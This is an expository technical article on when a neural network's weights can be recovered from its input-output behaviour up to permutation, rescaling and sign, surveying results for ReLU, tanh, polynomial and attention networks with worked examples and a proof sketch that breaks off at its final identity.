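# Recovering a trained network's internal modules from its input-output behaviour, up to permutation and sign

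## What it means to recover a network from its behaviour

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets the parameters so that the formula turns inputs into useful outputs, such as a label for a photograph given its pixels. Anyone who can feed inputs to the trained network can observe its outputs, but the parameters may stay hidden, and two quite different sets of parameters can produce exactly the same outputs. Parameter recovery is the problem of working out the parameters from the outputs. Theoretical work on this problem goes back at least to the early 1990s and studies when the outputs determine the parameters except for harmless choices, such as the order in which the network's parts are listed.

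### Neurons, layers and parameters

A neuron, the basic part of a network, takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function, the activation function. These weights are called the neuron's weight row because the weights of several neurons fit into a matrix with one row per neuron.

Two activation functions matter most here. ReLU (rectified linear unit) keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero, so ReLU(t) = max(t, 0). The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is a smooth S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

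Neurons that take the same inputs in parallel form a layer. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers, and a deep network has several of them. The output layer usually takes weighted sums of the last hidden layer's outputs and adds a bias, with no activation function. For a fixed architecture, meaning the number of layers and the number of neurons in each, the weights and biases θ determine a function f. Mathematicians call the map from θ to f the realization map, and recovery means working back from f to θ.

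### Two parameter settings, one function

It is impossible to literally recover a network from its behaviour. Below are two versions of a ReLU network with two inputs, one hidden layer of two neurons, and an output that adds the neurons' weighted activations. Both are evaluated at the input (2, 1).

| | Weight row | Bias | Total at (2, 1) | Outgoing weight | Contribution to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
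| Version A, neuron 1 | (1, 2) | −1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Version A, neuron 2 | (3, −1) | 0 | 5 | −1 | −5 |
| Version B, neuron 1 | (3, −1) | 0 | 5 | −1 | −5 |
| Version B, neuron 2 | (4, 8) | −4 | 12 | 0.5 | 6 |

Both versions output 1 at this input, and they agree at every other input too. Version B lists the neurons in the opposite order, which doesn't change their sum. It also multiplies one neuron's weight row and bias by 4 and divides its outgoing weight by 4. These two changes cancel because ReLU(λt) = λ·ReLU(t) for every positive λ. The factor has to be positive. A factor of −1 would turn the neuron's total of 3 into −3, which ReLU would set to 0, and no outgoing weight could then restore the neuron's contribution of 6.

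ReLU networks have two trivial symmetries, which change the weights but not the function the network computes. The neurons within a hidden layer can be permuted, and a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias can be multiplied by a positive constant if its outgoing weights are divided by the same constant. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, call these the two "obvious" isomorphisms and note that some networks have more. Rescaling fails for tanh because the curve flattens out, but since tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged.

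*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) calls the set of all parameter settings of one architecture that compute a given function a fibre. A setting is identifiable when its fibre contains only the settings that the trivial symmetries produce from it. The fibre of a ReLU network is always infinite, because multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (Dinh and Ho, 2020) shows that the fibre is finite for a tanh network with one hidden layer and no redundant neurons. If such a network has two hidden neurons, its fibre has eight members, because the neurons can be in either order and each can have either sign.

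Parameter settings that differ only by trivial symmetries always compute the same function. The converse, that settings computing the same function differ only by trivial symmetries, holds only under certain conditions, and the main theorem of *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives one set of them. The converse fails, for example, when every outgoing weight of a hidden neuron is zero, because its incoming weights can then take any value without affecting the output. A symmetry like this, beyond the trivial ones, is called a hidden symmetry. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) reports that ReLU networks also have symmetries that span at least three layers, which cannot be found by examining one layer at a time.

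The size of the fibre matters to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the field's aim as explaining how a model transforms and combines information across layers, as well as what information it represents. If someone claims that a network uses a certain mechanism, they might offer as evidence that the mechanism predicts every output. But if two settings with different mechanisms lie in the same fibre, that evidence supports both equally, and more evidence of the same kind can't distinguish them. Examining the network's internals helps, but may still leave more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments on networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation. Several circuits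 (subsets of the network's parts) could replicate the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Identifiability theorems address the earlier step of recovering weights from behaviour, not this further ambiguity about how to describe weights that are already known.

### Teachers, students and exact knowledge

Most work on recovery uses a teacher-student setup. The teacher is the network to be recovered. The student is a second network, trained only on inputs and the teacher's corresponding outputs until its own outputs match. The experimenter has both networks' parameters and can then align them to check whether they agree up to trivial symmetries.

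Recovery differs from distillation, where a smaller network is trained to imitate a larger one and a good approximation is enough. Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023) point out in *Expand-and-Cluster* that any remaining error is unacceptable for recovery, because a student network with a small error may imitate the original well but have the wrong parameters.

Most of the theorems assume that the student matches the teacher exactly on every possible input. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), for instance, assume infinitely many samples covering the whole input space in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*. Experiments provide only finite data, which brings difficulties of its own.

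Even when a network's outputs are known exactly, whether its parameters can be recovered can depend on the range of inputs. Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, use the absolute value |x| as an example. Two ReLU neurons compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Knowing the function on the whole number line determines the parameters up to trivial symmetries, but knowing it only on a bounded interval does not. Between −1 and 1, the network 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) − 1 gives exactly the same values, because its second neuron switches off only at x = 1 and so is linear on this interval. At x = 2, however, the first network outputs 2 and the second outputs 3.

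### Four questions that sound alike

"Can the parameters be recovered?" may mean at least four things, and a yes to one is compatible with a no to another.

In the strictest version of uniqueness, a parameter setting is identifiable if every other setting of the same architecture that computes the same function is a permuted and rescaled copy of it. Stock and Gribonval define identifiability more generally, relative to a set of allowed parameters and a set of inputs. Adding inputs or excluding alternative settings can make a setting easier to identify but never harder, so a theorem is stronger the fewer alternatives it excludes. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that whenever the input and all hidden layers have width at least two, every setting in a whole region of parameter space is identifiable in the strictest sense. Their theorem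 does not establish how much of parameter space that region fills. As Gegenfurtner and colleagues stress, the existence of identifiable settings does not imply that generic ones are identifiable.

A parameter setting is "generic", roughly, if it is free of coincidences. In the definition that Grillo and Montúfar use, the sets of inputs where neurons switch on or off must cross one another in the expected way, and certain products of weight matrices must have the largest possible rank, which rules out accidental cancellations. Settings that break these rules satisfy special polynomial equations, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution avoid them with probability one. The claim that generic settings are identifiable therefore means that identifiability is the normal case. Papers also describe a setting as identifiable *among* generic settings, which means only that no essentially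 different generic setting computes the same function, though a finely tuned, non-generic one still might.

Several well-known results are restricted in this way. For any eligible architecture whose layers never widen from input to output, Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, constructed a network whose function determines its weights up to permutation and rescaling. Grillo and Montúfar class this result as identifiability among generic parameters. They read Rolnick and Körding's reconstruction theorem more narrowly, as uniqueness among networks that meet extra geometric conditions.

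A weaker demand is local uniqueness, which considers only rivals close by. Stock and Gribonval call a setting locally identifiable if, within some small distance of it, every setting with the same function is a rescaled copy. They give a neat example of a function that passes this test and fails the global one. It slopes down to zero at x = 0, stays flat until x = 1, and then rises again:

f(x) = ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) − 1.

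At x = 3, the first formula gives 0 + 2 = 2 and the second gives 3 + 0 − 1 = 2. The two settings have output biases of 0 and −1, and they are not trivially related because permutation and rescaling never change the output bias. However, no continuous path leads from one setting to the other while computing f throughout. By contrast, the neuron with no outgoing weights rules out even local uniqueness, because its incoming weights can change freely without affecting the output. Stock and Gribonval argue that local uniqueness has some practical interest because training moves through parameter space in small steps. But it is not enough to support a claim about mechanism, since a distant setting may compute the same function in a different way.

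A proof that a network's parameters are unique may not provide a way to find them, and it may assume full access to the function, which no computer has. Rolnick and Körding give a method that queries a ReLU network at chosen inputs and locates where its output changes slope. In their experiments, it reconstructed the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. The more common approach is to train a student network to imitate the original, called the teacher, but training can fail to find a solution that exists. Martinelli and colleagues found that students as wide as the teacher got stuck at high error, even though a perfect match was possible by construction, while students four times as wide reliably came close to zero error. Schug and colleagues also say they cannot guarantee that gradient-based training reaches the solution their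 theorem describes.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues give an algorithm that decides in polynomial time whether two parameter settings give the same function, for generic parameters in a family of three-layer ReLU networks. It needs both sets of weights as input, so it can confirm a recovery but cannot carry one out.

### Three things called a module

So far the components have been single neurons. The literature on modular networks covers larger components, and what counts as recovering "the same module" depends on the component.

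A student neuron matches a teacher neuron if their incoming weights and biases agree after reordering, up to a positive factor for ReLU or a sign for tanh. Their outgoing weights must compensate for that factor or sign.

A module can also be a subnetwork whose output is added to the outputs of others, so that the whole network computes g₁(x) + g₂(x) + … Such modules are naturally compared as functions, so two subnetworks are the same module if they give the same output at every input, even if their weights differ. The same pairing of teacher and student subnetworks must hold for all inputs. The sum alone does not determine the subnetworks uniquely, because adding 5 to g₁ and subtracting 5 from g₂ leaves the total unchanged. A theorem about subnetworks must therefore either restrict what each may compute or accept answers up to such shifts.

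Experiments also differ in what they count as recovery. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) studies a network whose blocks feed into later layers instead of a plain sum. It fits a straight line between each block's output and a target function, so it counts a match up to linear scaling as success. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024) compares weights instead, using the cosine similarity between the directions in which learned and true modules project the input. This score ignores length. Two modules could score well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

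The remaining sense applies to networks that handle many tasks. A module is then a block of weights, and each task has its own recipe for combining the blocks. In the setup of Schug and colleagues, the first-layer weight matrix for a task is

W = z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + … + z_MΘ_M,

where the blocks Θ are common to all tasks and the numbers z belong to one task. The network that produces W from z is a hypernetwork, a network whose output is another network's weights. The survey *Modular Deep Learning* (2023) notes that modules generated in this way are "entangled", which violates a strict definition of modularity on which each module is autonomous.

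The blocks' weights are combined before the activation function acts, so a block need not correspond to a separate term in the output. The student also has no access to the recipe z, and training fits its own recipe for each task. The student's blocks can therefore be blends of the teacher's. If the teacher's blocks are A and B, a student that stores A + B and A − B can produce every combination the teacher can, because half the sum of its blocks is A and half the difference is B. Schug and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, a student that matches the teacher perfectly on every task has blocks that agree with the teacher's up to an invertible linear blend, together with a permutation and sign flips of the hidden neurons. The same blend, permutation and signs must work for all the blocks at once. Recovery in this sense identifies the set of weight matrices that the blocks can form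 together, but not which individual blocks the teacher used.

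## Permutation and sign in networks with smooth activation functions

In a tanh network, a hidden neuron with weight row w, bias b and outgoing weight a contributes a·tanh(w·x + b) to the output. The sign flip from the previous section turns this into −a·tanh(−w·x − b), which has the same value because tanh is odd, meaning tanh(−t) = −tanh(t). With a single input, 2·tanh(3x − 1) and −2·tanh(−3x + 1) both give about 1.93 at x = 1. The sign of w therefore can't be recovered from the function alone.

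A sign flip does not change the length of w, the set of inputs at which the neuron's total is zero, or the product a·w. If a neuron is positive on photographs of cats, an equivalent network has a neuron that is negative on them, so only the boundary between positive and negative inputs has a meaning that doesn't depend on the choice of parameters.

A layer of h tanh neurons has 2^h·h! equivalent settings, which gives the eight settings for two neurons. Three neurons have 8 × 6 = 48, and ten have about 3.7 billion. In a deep network the counts for the hidden layers multiply, so two hidden layers of three neurons each have 48 × 48 = 2,304 settings. The ambiguity is easy to remove in a network with one hidden layer and one output. One can flip signs until every outgoing weight is positive, then sort the neurons by outgoing weight, breaking ties by weight row and bias.

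### Tanh networks with one hidden layer

Robert Hecht-Nielsen asked whether feedforward networks have any symmetries besides permutation and sign changes. Héctor Sussmann answered this in 1992 for tanh networks with one hidden layer. His theorem, which Dinh and Ho restate, concerns "irreducible" networks. These satisfy three conditions, each of which rules out one kind of redundancy.

| Condition | What happens if it fails | How to shrink the network |
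|---|---|---|
| No outgoing weight is zero | The neuron's w and b can take any values | Delete the neuron |
| No weight row is zero | The neuron adds the constant a·tanh(b), which the output bias could supply | Delete the neuron and add a·tanh(b) to the output bias |
| No two neurons have the same w and b, or exactly opposite w and b | The two neurons compute tanh(z) and ±tanh(z), so only a₁ ± a₂ affects the output | Merge the two neurons |

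A network that breaks any of these conditions has infinitely many equivalent parameter settings, even without counting permutations and sign changes. It also has more hidden neurons than necessary. Sussmann proved the converse too, that no network with fewer hidden neurons computes the same function as an irreducible network.

The proof depends on a lemma about sums of tanh curves, which Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020) also use in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*. Suppose several stretched and shifted copies of tanh, each with a non-zero coefficient, add up to a constant, and no smaller subset of them is linearly dependent together with the constants. Then there are exactly two copies, and they are either identical or negatives of each other.

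Uniqueness follows from subtracting the hidden-layer sums of two irreducible networks that compute the same function. The difference is constant, and by the lemma, its terms cancel in pairs. Irreducibility rules out pairs within one network, so each neuron pairs with a neuron in the other network. Paired neurons have the same weights, biases and outgoing weights up to sign, and the two output biases are equal.

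The theorem allows colinear weight rows, such as those of the neurons tanh(x) and tanh(2x). Neither function is a multiple of the other, so both neurons can be recovered. With ReLU, the corresponding neurons would merge, because ReLU(2x) = 2·ReLU(x).

Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy Sussmann's conditions with probability one. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) describes the exceptions as a vanishing minority whose fibres are richer because of redundant neurons. But training does not draw weights at random, and a network with more neurons than its task needs may well end up near one of these exceptions, where the theorem is of little use.

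### Other activations and recurrent networks

Kůrková and Kainen (1994), in *Functionally Equivalent Feedforward Neural Networks*, characterised the equivalent parameter settings of networks with one hidden layer for a much broader class of activation functions. As Dinh and Ho state the result for tanh, any two settings that give the same function differ by interchanges of neurons and sign flips. The result requires irreducibility, which they assume separately, because a network containing a neuron with a zero outgoing weight would be a counterexample.

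Albertini and Sontag (1993), in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, study recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into one another over time. They introduce their result with a calculation for one neuron that also shows why only the sign is lost. Suppose that c·σ(bμ) = c′·σ(b′μ) for every number μ, where σ is the activation. Differentiating once at μ = 0 gives cb = c′b′, if σ has a non-zero slope at 0. Differentiating three times gives cb³ = c′b′³, if the third derivative is also non-zero at 0. If cb is not zero, dividing the second equation by the first gives b² = b′², so b′ is either b or −b.

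A linear activation has no third derivative to use, and then only the product cb is recoverable. The same contrast appears in their theorem for whole networks. One of their models is

dx/dt = −x + σ(Ax + Bu), y = Cx,

where u is the input signal, x lists the neurons' states, y is the output signal, and A, B and C are weight matrices. The network starts at x = 0. If σ is the identity, one can replace the states by any invertible linear blend of them and adjust A, B and C to compensate, so the neurons have no recoverable identity at all. If σ is odd and smooth with a non-zero slope at zero, and some derivative beyond the second is non-zero there, Albertini and Sontag prove that two generic networks with the same behaviour have the same number of neurons and the same weights up to permutation and sign. For activations that are not odd, under similar conditions, only permutations remain. "Generic"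 here means that the weights avoid the zeros of a finite list of polynomials.

Nonlinearity is thus what makes individual neurons recoverable. It reduces an infinite group of possible blends to a finite set of permutations and flips.

### Reading a deep network from its poles

Sussmann's lemma does not directly cover deep networks, where a later neuron's inputs are themselves sums of tanh curves. Fefferman (1994) proved in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* that, under generic conditions, a deep tanh network's function determines its number of layers, the width of each layer, and all the weights and biases up to permutation and sign. Fefferman and Markel sketch the proof, which allows the input to be a complex number, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*.

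For real inputs tanh stays between −1 and 1, but for complex inputs it becomes infinite at isolated points called poles, at ±πi/2, ±3πi/2, ±5πi/2 and so on. In principle, its values on even a short real interval determine its values at complex inputs, through a process called analytic continuation. ReLU networks lack this property, so the two formulas for |x| in the previous section could agree between −1 and 1 but differ outside that interval.

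A single neuron tanh(wt + b) with one input t has poles wherever wt + b equals an odd multiple of πi/2. These points form an evenly spaced column in the complex plane, with real part −b/w and gaps of π/|w|. If the real part is 3 and the gaps are π/2, then |w| = 2 and b = −3w. The neuron could be either tanh(2t − 6) or tanh(−2t + 6), because both have the same poles.

Poles also explain why tanh neurons in one layer cannot cancel unless they match up to sign, and Vlačić and Bölcskei give an argument of this kind. The neuron with the largest |w| has the poles closest to the real axis, at height π/(2|w|) and real part −b/w. Another neuron could cancel one of these poles only if it had a pole at the same point. A neuron with a smaller weight has no pole that close to the axis, so the other neuron would need the same |w| and the same −b/w. It would then be the same neuron up to sign, which irreducibility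 rules out.

For a deep network, Fefferman and Markel first reduce the problem to one input and one output by varying one input at a time and looking at one output at a time. Suppose a first-layer neuron has a pole at t₀. Near t₀, its output behaves like A/(t − t₀) for some constant A. A second-layer neuron multiplies this output by a weight and adds terms that, in the simplest case, remain finite. As t approaches t₀, the total grows without limit and passes through infinitely many of the values at which tanh has a pole, so the second-layer neuron has infinitely many poles that accumulate at t₀. Third-layer poles accumulate at each second-layer pole in the same way.

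The network's depth can be found from this nesting by starting with all the singularities of the output function, keeping only the points at which others accumulate, and repeating until nothing is left. The number of rounds equals the number of tanh layers, counting the output layer, to which Fefferman also applies tanh. The last nonempty set consists, roughly, of the first layer's poles. These form columns of evenly spaced points, one column for each neuron, and the columns determine the first layer's weights and biases up to sign.

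The later layers are recovered one at a time. Second-layer poles cluster near each first-layer pole t₀, and the change of variable s = A/(t − t₀) spreads them out. Far from the origin in s, they form nearly evenly spaced sequences, one for each second-layer neuron, with gaps of π/|v|. The number of sequences gives the layer's width, and the gaps give the magnitudes |v| of its weights. Recovering the biases and choosing the signs consistently takes more work.

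The method needs the sequences to be separable, and sometimes they are not. The odd integers and the even integers together make up all the integers, so two sequences can look exactly like one finer sequence. Fefferman's generic conditions prevent such coincidences. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, state them as follows:

- Every bias is non-zero, and the biases within a layer have different absolute values.
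- Every weight is non-zero.
- For any two neurons in a layer of width D, the ratio of their weights from the same earlier neuron is not a fraction p/q with whole numbers p and q and 1 ≤ q ≤ 100D².

In a layer of two neurons, the ratio condition excludes every fraction with a denominator of at most 400. Random weights satisfy all three conditions with probability one. But Vlačić and Bölcskei object that practitioners would hardly call the conditions generic, since they exclude every network with a zero bias or a missing connection. Even under these conditions, two neurons in the same layer may have a pole at the same point, and their effects on the next layer may cancel, so the singularity disappears from the output. Fefferman's full proof handles this case with approximate versions of the sets of singularities.

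None of this is a practical way to extract weights, because analytic continuation requires exact values of the function, and a tiny measurement error can change the singularities completely.

### Identities that generate equivalent networks

Fefferman had asked for the weakest possible conditions, and Vlačić and Bölcskei's 2020 paper supplies them for tanh. It starts from the activation function ρ and collects its "affine symmetries", which are identities of the form

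α₁ρ(β₁t + γ₁) + … + αₙρ(βₙt + γₙ) = ζ for every t,

where ζ is a constant and no smaller selection of the terms, taken together with the constants, is already linearly dependent. The oddness of tanh is one such identity, tanh(t) + tanh(−t) = 0. The logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) satisfies σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1, so a sign flip works there as well if the next layer's biases absorb the constant.

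Each identity is a recipe for editing a network without changing its function, because one can replace some of its terms by the others. The recipe can even change the number of neurons. The clipped ReLU, ρ(t) = min(1, max(0, t)), satisfies

ρ(t) = ½ρ(2t) + ½ρ(2t − 1).

At t = 0.75, for example, the right-hand side is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75. One neuron can therefore be replaced by two, one of those by two more, and so on without limit, so the function of a clipped-ReLU network does not determine even the width of its layers.

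Vlačić and Bölcskei consider networks in which every hidden neuron has a route to the output and no identity can remove a neuron. They prove that the edits connect every pair of such networks with the same function exactly when the only such network that computes the zero function is the trivial one without neurons. They compare this to linear algebra, where a linear map sends different vectors to different results exactly when it sends only the zero vector to zero.

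For tanh, they prove that no such zero network exists. The proof works layer by layer, using the density of poles along lines in the complex plane to show that some poles always remain uncancelled. They then extend the result to several inputs by fixing the inputs one at a time at suitable constants. By Sussmann's lemma, oddness is the only nontrivial affine symmetry of tanh, so permutations and sign flips are the only ways to obtain an equivalent network.

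The resulting conditions are close to Sussmann's, applied at every depth. Each neuron must have some path to the output, and no two neurons may take the same inputs with weights and biases that are equal or exactly opposite. Zero biases, missing connections and connections that skip layers are allowed. For tanh networks whose exact function is known, this settles the question of uniqueness up to permutation and sign.

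ReLU does not fit the scheme because, besides the affine symmetry of positive rescaling, it satisfies identities that involve more than one layer. The simplest is ReLU(ReLU(t)) = ReLU(t). A network that subtracts one side of this equation from the other computes zero, but no single-layer identity can simplify it. Vlačić and Bölcskei give such zero networks for ReLU, leaky ReLU (which has a small positive slope for negative inputs), the absolute value and the clipped ReLU. A theory of these activations would have to allow edits that use multi-layer identities.

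Their 2019 paper constructs smooth activation functions, arbitrarily close to the clipped ReLU, for which a network can be recovered up to permutation as long as no layer contains two identical neurons and no neuron is disconnected. Under the same conditions, recovery fails for the clipped ReLU itself. Uniqueness may therefore depend on differences between activation functions that are too small for any experiment of limited precision to detect.

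### Traces of the symmetries in trained networks

Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, use identifiability to predict what the weights of a trained network look like. If an identifiable tanh network gives the same output when the input image is mirrored from left to right, then mirroring every weight row in its first layer produces a second network with the same function. By identifiability, the two networks have the same neurons up to order and sign. The mirror image of each first-layer neuron's weights, or the negative of that mirror image, must therefore be the weights of a neuron in the same layer, possibly the same neuron.

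They trained small networks on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, with a penalty that encouraged symmetry under mirroring. With tanh after the first layer, the 64 first-layer weight patterns were symmetric or came in the predicted pairs. They also measured how well a linear map could predict the first layer's response to a mirrored input from its response to the original. For networks trained to reproduce their input, the median relative error was 0.029 with tanh and 0.40 with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. For classifiers, it was 0.077 with tanh and 0.19 with GELU.

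Shahverdi and colleagues attribute the difference to the identity GELU(x) − GELU(−x) = x, which ReLU also satisfies. This identity lets a pair of neurons pass a signal through unchanged, so the network can respect mirroring without matching its neurons one to one. The GELU error in the reproduction task fell to 0.11 after the second linear layer, where the pairs recombine. The experiment illustrates the theorem but does not quite test it, because the networks respected mirroring only approximately and all of them used GELU in their later layers.

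### Polynomial activations

Networks with the activation t^r, where r is a whole number of at least 2, have a larger set of trivial symmetries. Since (λt)^r = λ^r·t^r, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any non-zero λ and dividing its outgoing weights by λ^r leaves the network's function unchanged. λ can be negative, so the sign again cannot be recovered. When r is even, flipping the sign of the incoming weights and bias requires no change to the outgoing weights.

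Low powers also have hidden symmetries. With r = 2,

x² + y² = ½(x + y)² + ½(x − y)²,

so two neurons that read x and y are interchangeable with two neurons that read x + y and x − y. A second output can remove the ambiguity. If the same neurons must also produce x² − y², the alternative pair fails, because any combination of (x + y)² and (x − y)² without an xy term is a multiple of x² + y².

Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, turn such observations into a general condition. Consider a network without biases that has d₀ inputs, d₁ hidden neurons and d₂ outputs, with d₀ and d₁ at least 2. Generic weights are identifiable, up to permutation and non-zero rescaling, whenever

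r ≥ (2d₁ − min(d₂, d₁)) / (min(d₁, d₀) − 1).

With two inputs and two hidden neurons, the bound is 3 for one output and 2 for two outputs, which agrees with the example. The proof treats the network as a tensor, a many-dimensional table of numbers, and uses known theorems on when a tensor splits into simple terms in only one way.

The main theorem of Usevich and colleagues reduces deep networks to pairs of adjacent layers. If some pair is not identifiable by itself, neither is the whole network. The converse nearly holds. If every pair passes a slightly stricter test, the deep network is identifiable too. The test replaces the number of inputs to each pair with the smallest width anywhere earlier in the network, since a narrow layer limits the variety of signals that reach later ones. For a hidden layer of eight neurons followed by another layer of eight, the test requires an activation power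 of at least 8/7 if all earlier layers have width eight, so squaring is enough. If an earlier layer has width two, the bound rises to 8. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a lower power might still work.

The conclusion for deep networks is also weaker than full identifiability. It guarantees that a generic function has finitely many parameter settings that are not trivially related, but there may be more than one. This weaker result covers networks whose layers never widen, under mild conditions, and networks that narrow and then widen, if they widen slowly enough relative to the powers. Usevich and colleagues extend the analysis to networks with biases. The reduction to adjacent pairs does not carry over to ReLU networks, whose hidden symmetries can span more layers.

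A polynomial activation with several terms leaves less freedom in the weights than a single power does. For t² + t³, rescaling a neuron's input by λ multiplies one term by λ² and the other by λ³, so no single outgoing weight can compensate unless λ = 1. Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2025), in *Learning on a Razor's Edge*, show that for a generic polynomial activation of sufficiently high degree, only finitely many weight settings give the same function as a generic setting. They need to find only one such polynomial of each degree, because the property then extends to almost all polynomials of that degree. They choose one with few terms, treat each term as the activation of a single-power network, and intersect the sets of possible weights. *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable* (2026) concerns polynomial networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input back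 to its output.

### Attention

Attention layers, the main component of the transformers used in current language models, process a sequence of vectors called tokens. Each attention head in a layer computes how strongly every token should draw on every other, then mixes the tokens accordingly. These strengths depend on the query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Changes to both matrices that preserve this product have no effect on the network's output, so at best the product can be recovered.

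Shahverdi and colleagues (2026) treat a head as the counterpart of a neuron. Heads can be permuted like neurons, but each head has much more freedom than a change of sign. Any invertible linear transformation of a head's output vectors leaves the network's function unchanged if the next layer undoes it. So even a complete uniqueness theorem would determine the individual coordinates inside a head only up to such a transformation.

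Such a theorem exists so far only for a simplified case. Shahverdi and colleagues credit Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2025) with proving it for deep networks that have one head per layer and use linear attention, which omits the softmax function that normally turns attention strengths into positive weights summing to one. Shahverdi and colleagues list identifiability as an open problem for deep networks with softmax attention.

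## Non-colinear weight rows in ReLU networks with one hidden layer

Flipping the sign of a tanh neuron never changes the network's function, so the sign can't be recovered from that function. With ReLU, flipping a neuron almost always changes the function, and only special groups of neurons can flip together without changing it. But if two ReLU neurons have colinear weight rows, meaning that one row is a multiple of the other, it may be impossible to tell from the function that there are two of them.

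### A theorem for networks without biases

The simplest case is a network with h hidden neurons, one output and no biases:

f(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁·x) + … + a_h·ReLU(w_h·x).

The modules to recover here are single neurons, each with a weight row wᵢ and an outgoing weight aᵢ. In an appendix, Schug and colleagues prove a uniqueness theorem for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, as a first step towards their result on many tasks. The theorem assumes that none of the teacher's outgoing weights is zero and no two of its weight rows are colinear. (A row of zeros counts as colinear with every other row.) It also assumes that the student has the same number of hidden neurons as the teacher and zero average error over a distribution that reaches every part of the input space. Since both functions are continuous, they agree at every input.

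Under these conditions, each teacher neuron has exactly one partner in the student. Let âᵢ and ŵᵢ be the outgoing weight and weight row of neuron i's partner. Then:

- aᵢ and âᵢ have the same sign.
- The product âᵢŵᵢ equals either aᵢwᵢ or −aᵢwᵢ.
- The sum of all the products âᵢŵᵢ equals the sum of all the products aᵢwᵢ.

Conversely, every student that satisfies these three statements computes the teacher's function.

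The theorem compares the products âᵢŵᵢ and aᵢwᵢ because positive rescaling leaves them unchanged. If âᵢŵᵢ = aᵢwᵢ, the partner is a rescaled copy of the teacher's neuron. If âᵢŵᵢ = −aᵢwᵢ, the partner's weight row points the opposite way but its outgoing weight keeps its sign, whereas a tanh flip reverses both. A flipped ReLU neuron is active exactly where the original is inactive.

Both conditions apply only to the teacher. The student could in principle have colinear rows or idle neurons, so the proof has to rule out both.

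### The proof

Each ReLU neuron puts a crease in the function along the hyperplane w·x = 0, which is a line through the origin if there are two inputs. The neuron is linear on either side of the hyperplane, and its slope changes abruptly there. The proof matches the creases of the two networks and then resolves what the creases do not determine.

Subtracting the student from the teacher gives a sum of 2h terms of the form c·ReLU(w·x), where c is aᵢ for a teacher neuron and −âⱼ for a student neuron. This sum is zero at every input.

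Next, we sort the 2h weight rows into groups of colinear rows, setting aside any student neuron whose weight row is zero. Two neurons share a hyperplane exactly when their rows are in the same group. Rows in the same group may point in opposite directions.

For any group, we can choose a point x₀ that lies on its hyperplane but on no other group's, because the other hyperplanes intersect this one in finitely many lower-dimensional sets, which cannot cover it. Within a small enough ball around x₀, each neuron outside the group is either active throughout or inactive throughout, so together these neurons contribute a single linear function v·x.

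The group's hyperplane cuts the ball in half. On one half, only the group's rows that point towards that half are active, and on the other half only the opposite rows are. Since the whole sum is zero on both halves, so is its slope:

v + (sum of c·w over rows pointing one way) = 0,

v + (sum of c·w over rows pointing the other way) = 0.

Subtracting one equation from the other removes v, so the two sums of c·w must be equal. This holds for each group separately, whatever the rest of the network does.

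The last step of the matching counts neurons, and it is the only step where the proof needs the teacher's rows to be non-colinear. Under that condition, each group contains at most one teacher neuron, so the h teacher neurons occupy h different groups. Each of these groups must also contain a student neuron, because a teacher neuron alone in its group could balance only if aᵢwᵢ were zero, which the conditions exclude. The student has only h neurons, so each teacher neuron is matched with exactly one student neuron and none is left over. The balance equation becomes aᵢwᵢ = âᵢŵᵢ if the two rows point the same way and aᵢwᵢ = −âᵢŵᵢ if they point in opposite ways. In both cases the outgoing weights aᵢ and âᵢ have the same sign.

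The count fails for the teacher ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(2x₁), whose rows are colinear. A single student neuron, 3·ReLU(x₁), computes the same function. The student's second neuron can then have an outgoing weight of zero and any weight row.

The teacher neuron 3·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) gives a numerical example of the matching. When an input crosses the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 0 in the direction of (1, 2), the slope changes by 3 × (1, 2) = (3, 6). The student neuron 1.5·ReLU(2x₁ + 4x₂) produces the same change. The flipped neuron 1.5·ReLU(−2x₁ − 4x₂) does too, because its slope goes from (−3, −6) to zero. The two candidates therefore can't be distinguished by the slope change at the crease, but their outputs differ by 3x₁ + 6x₂.

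This linear difference is what remains to be settled, and one identity settles it:

ReLU(−u) = ReLU(u) − u.

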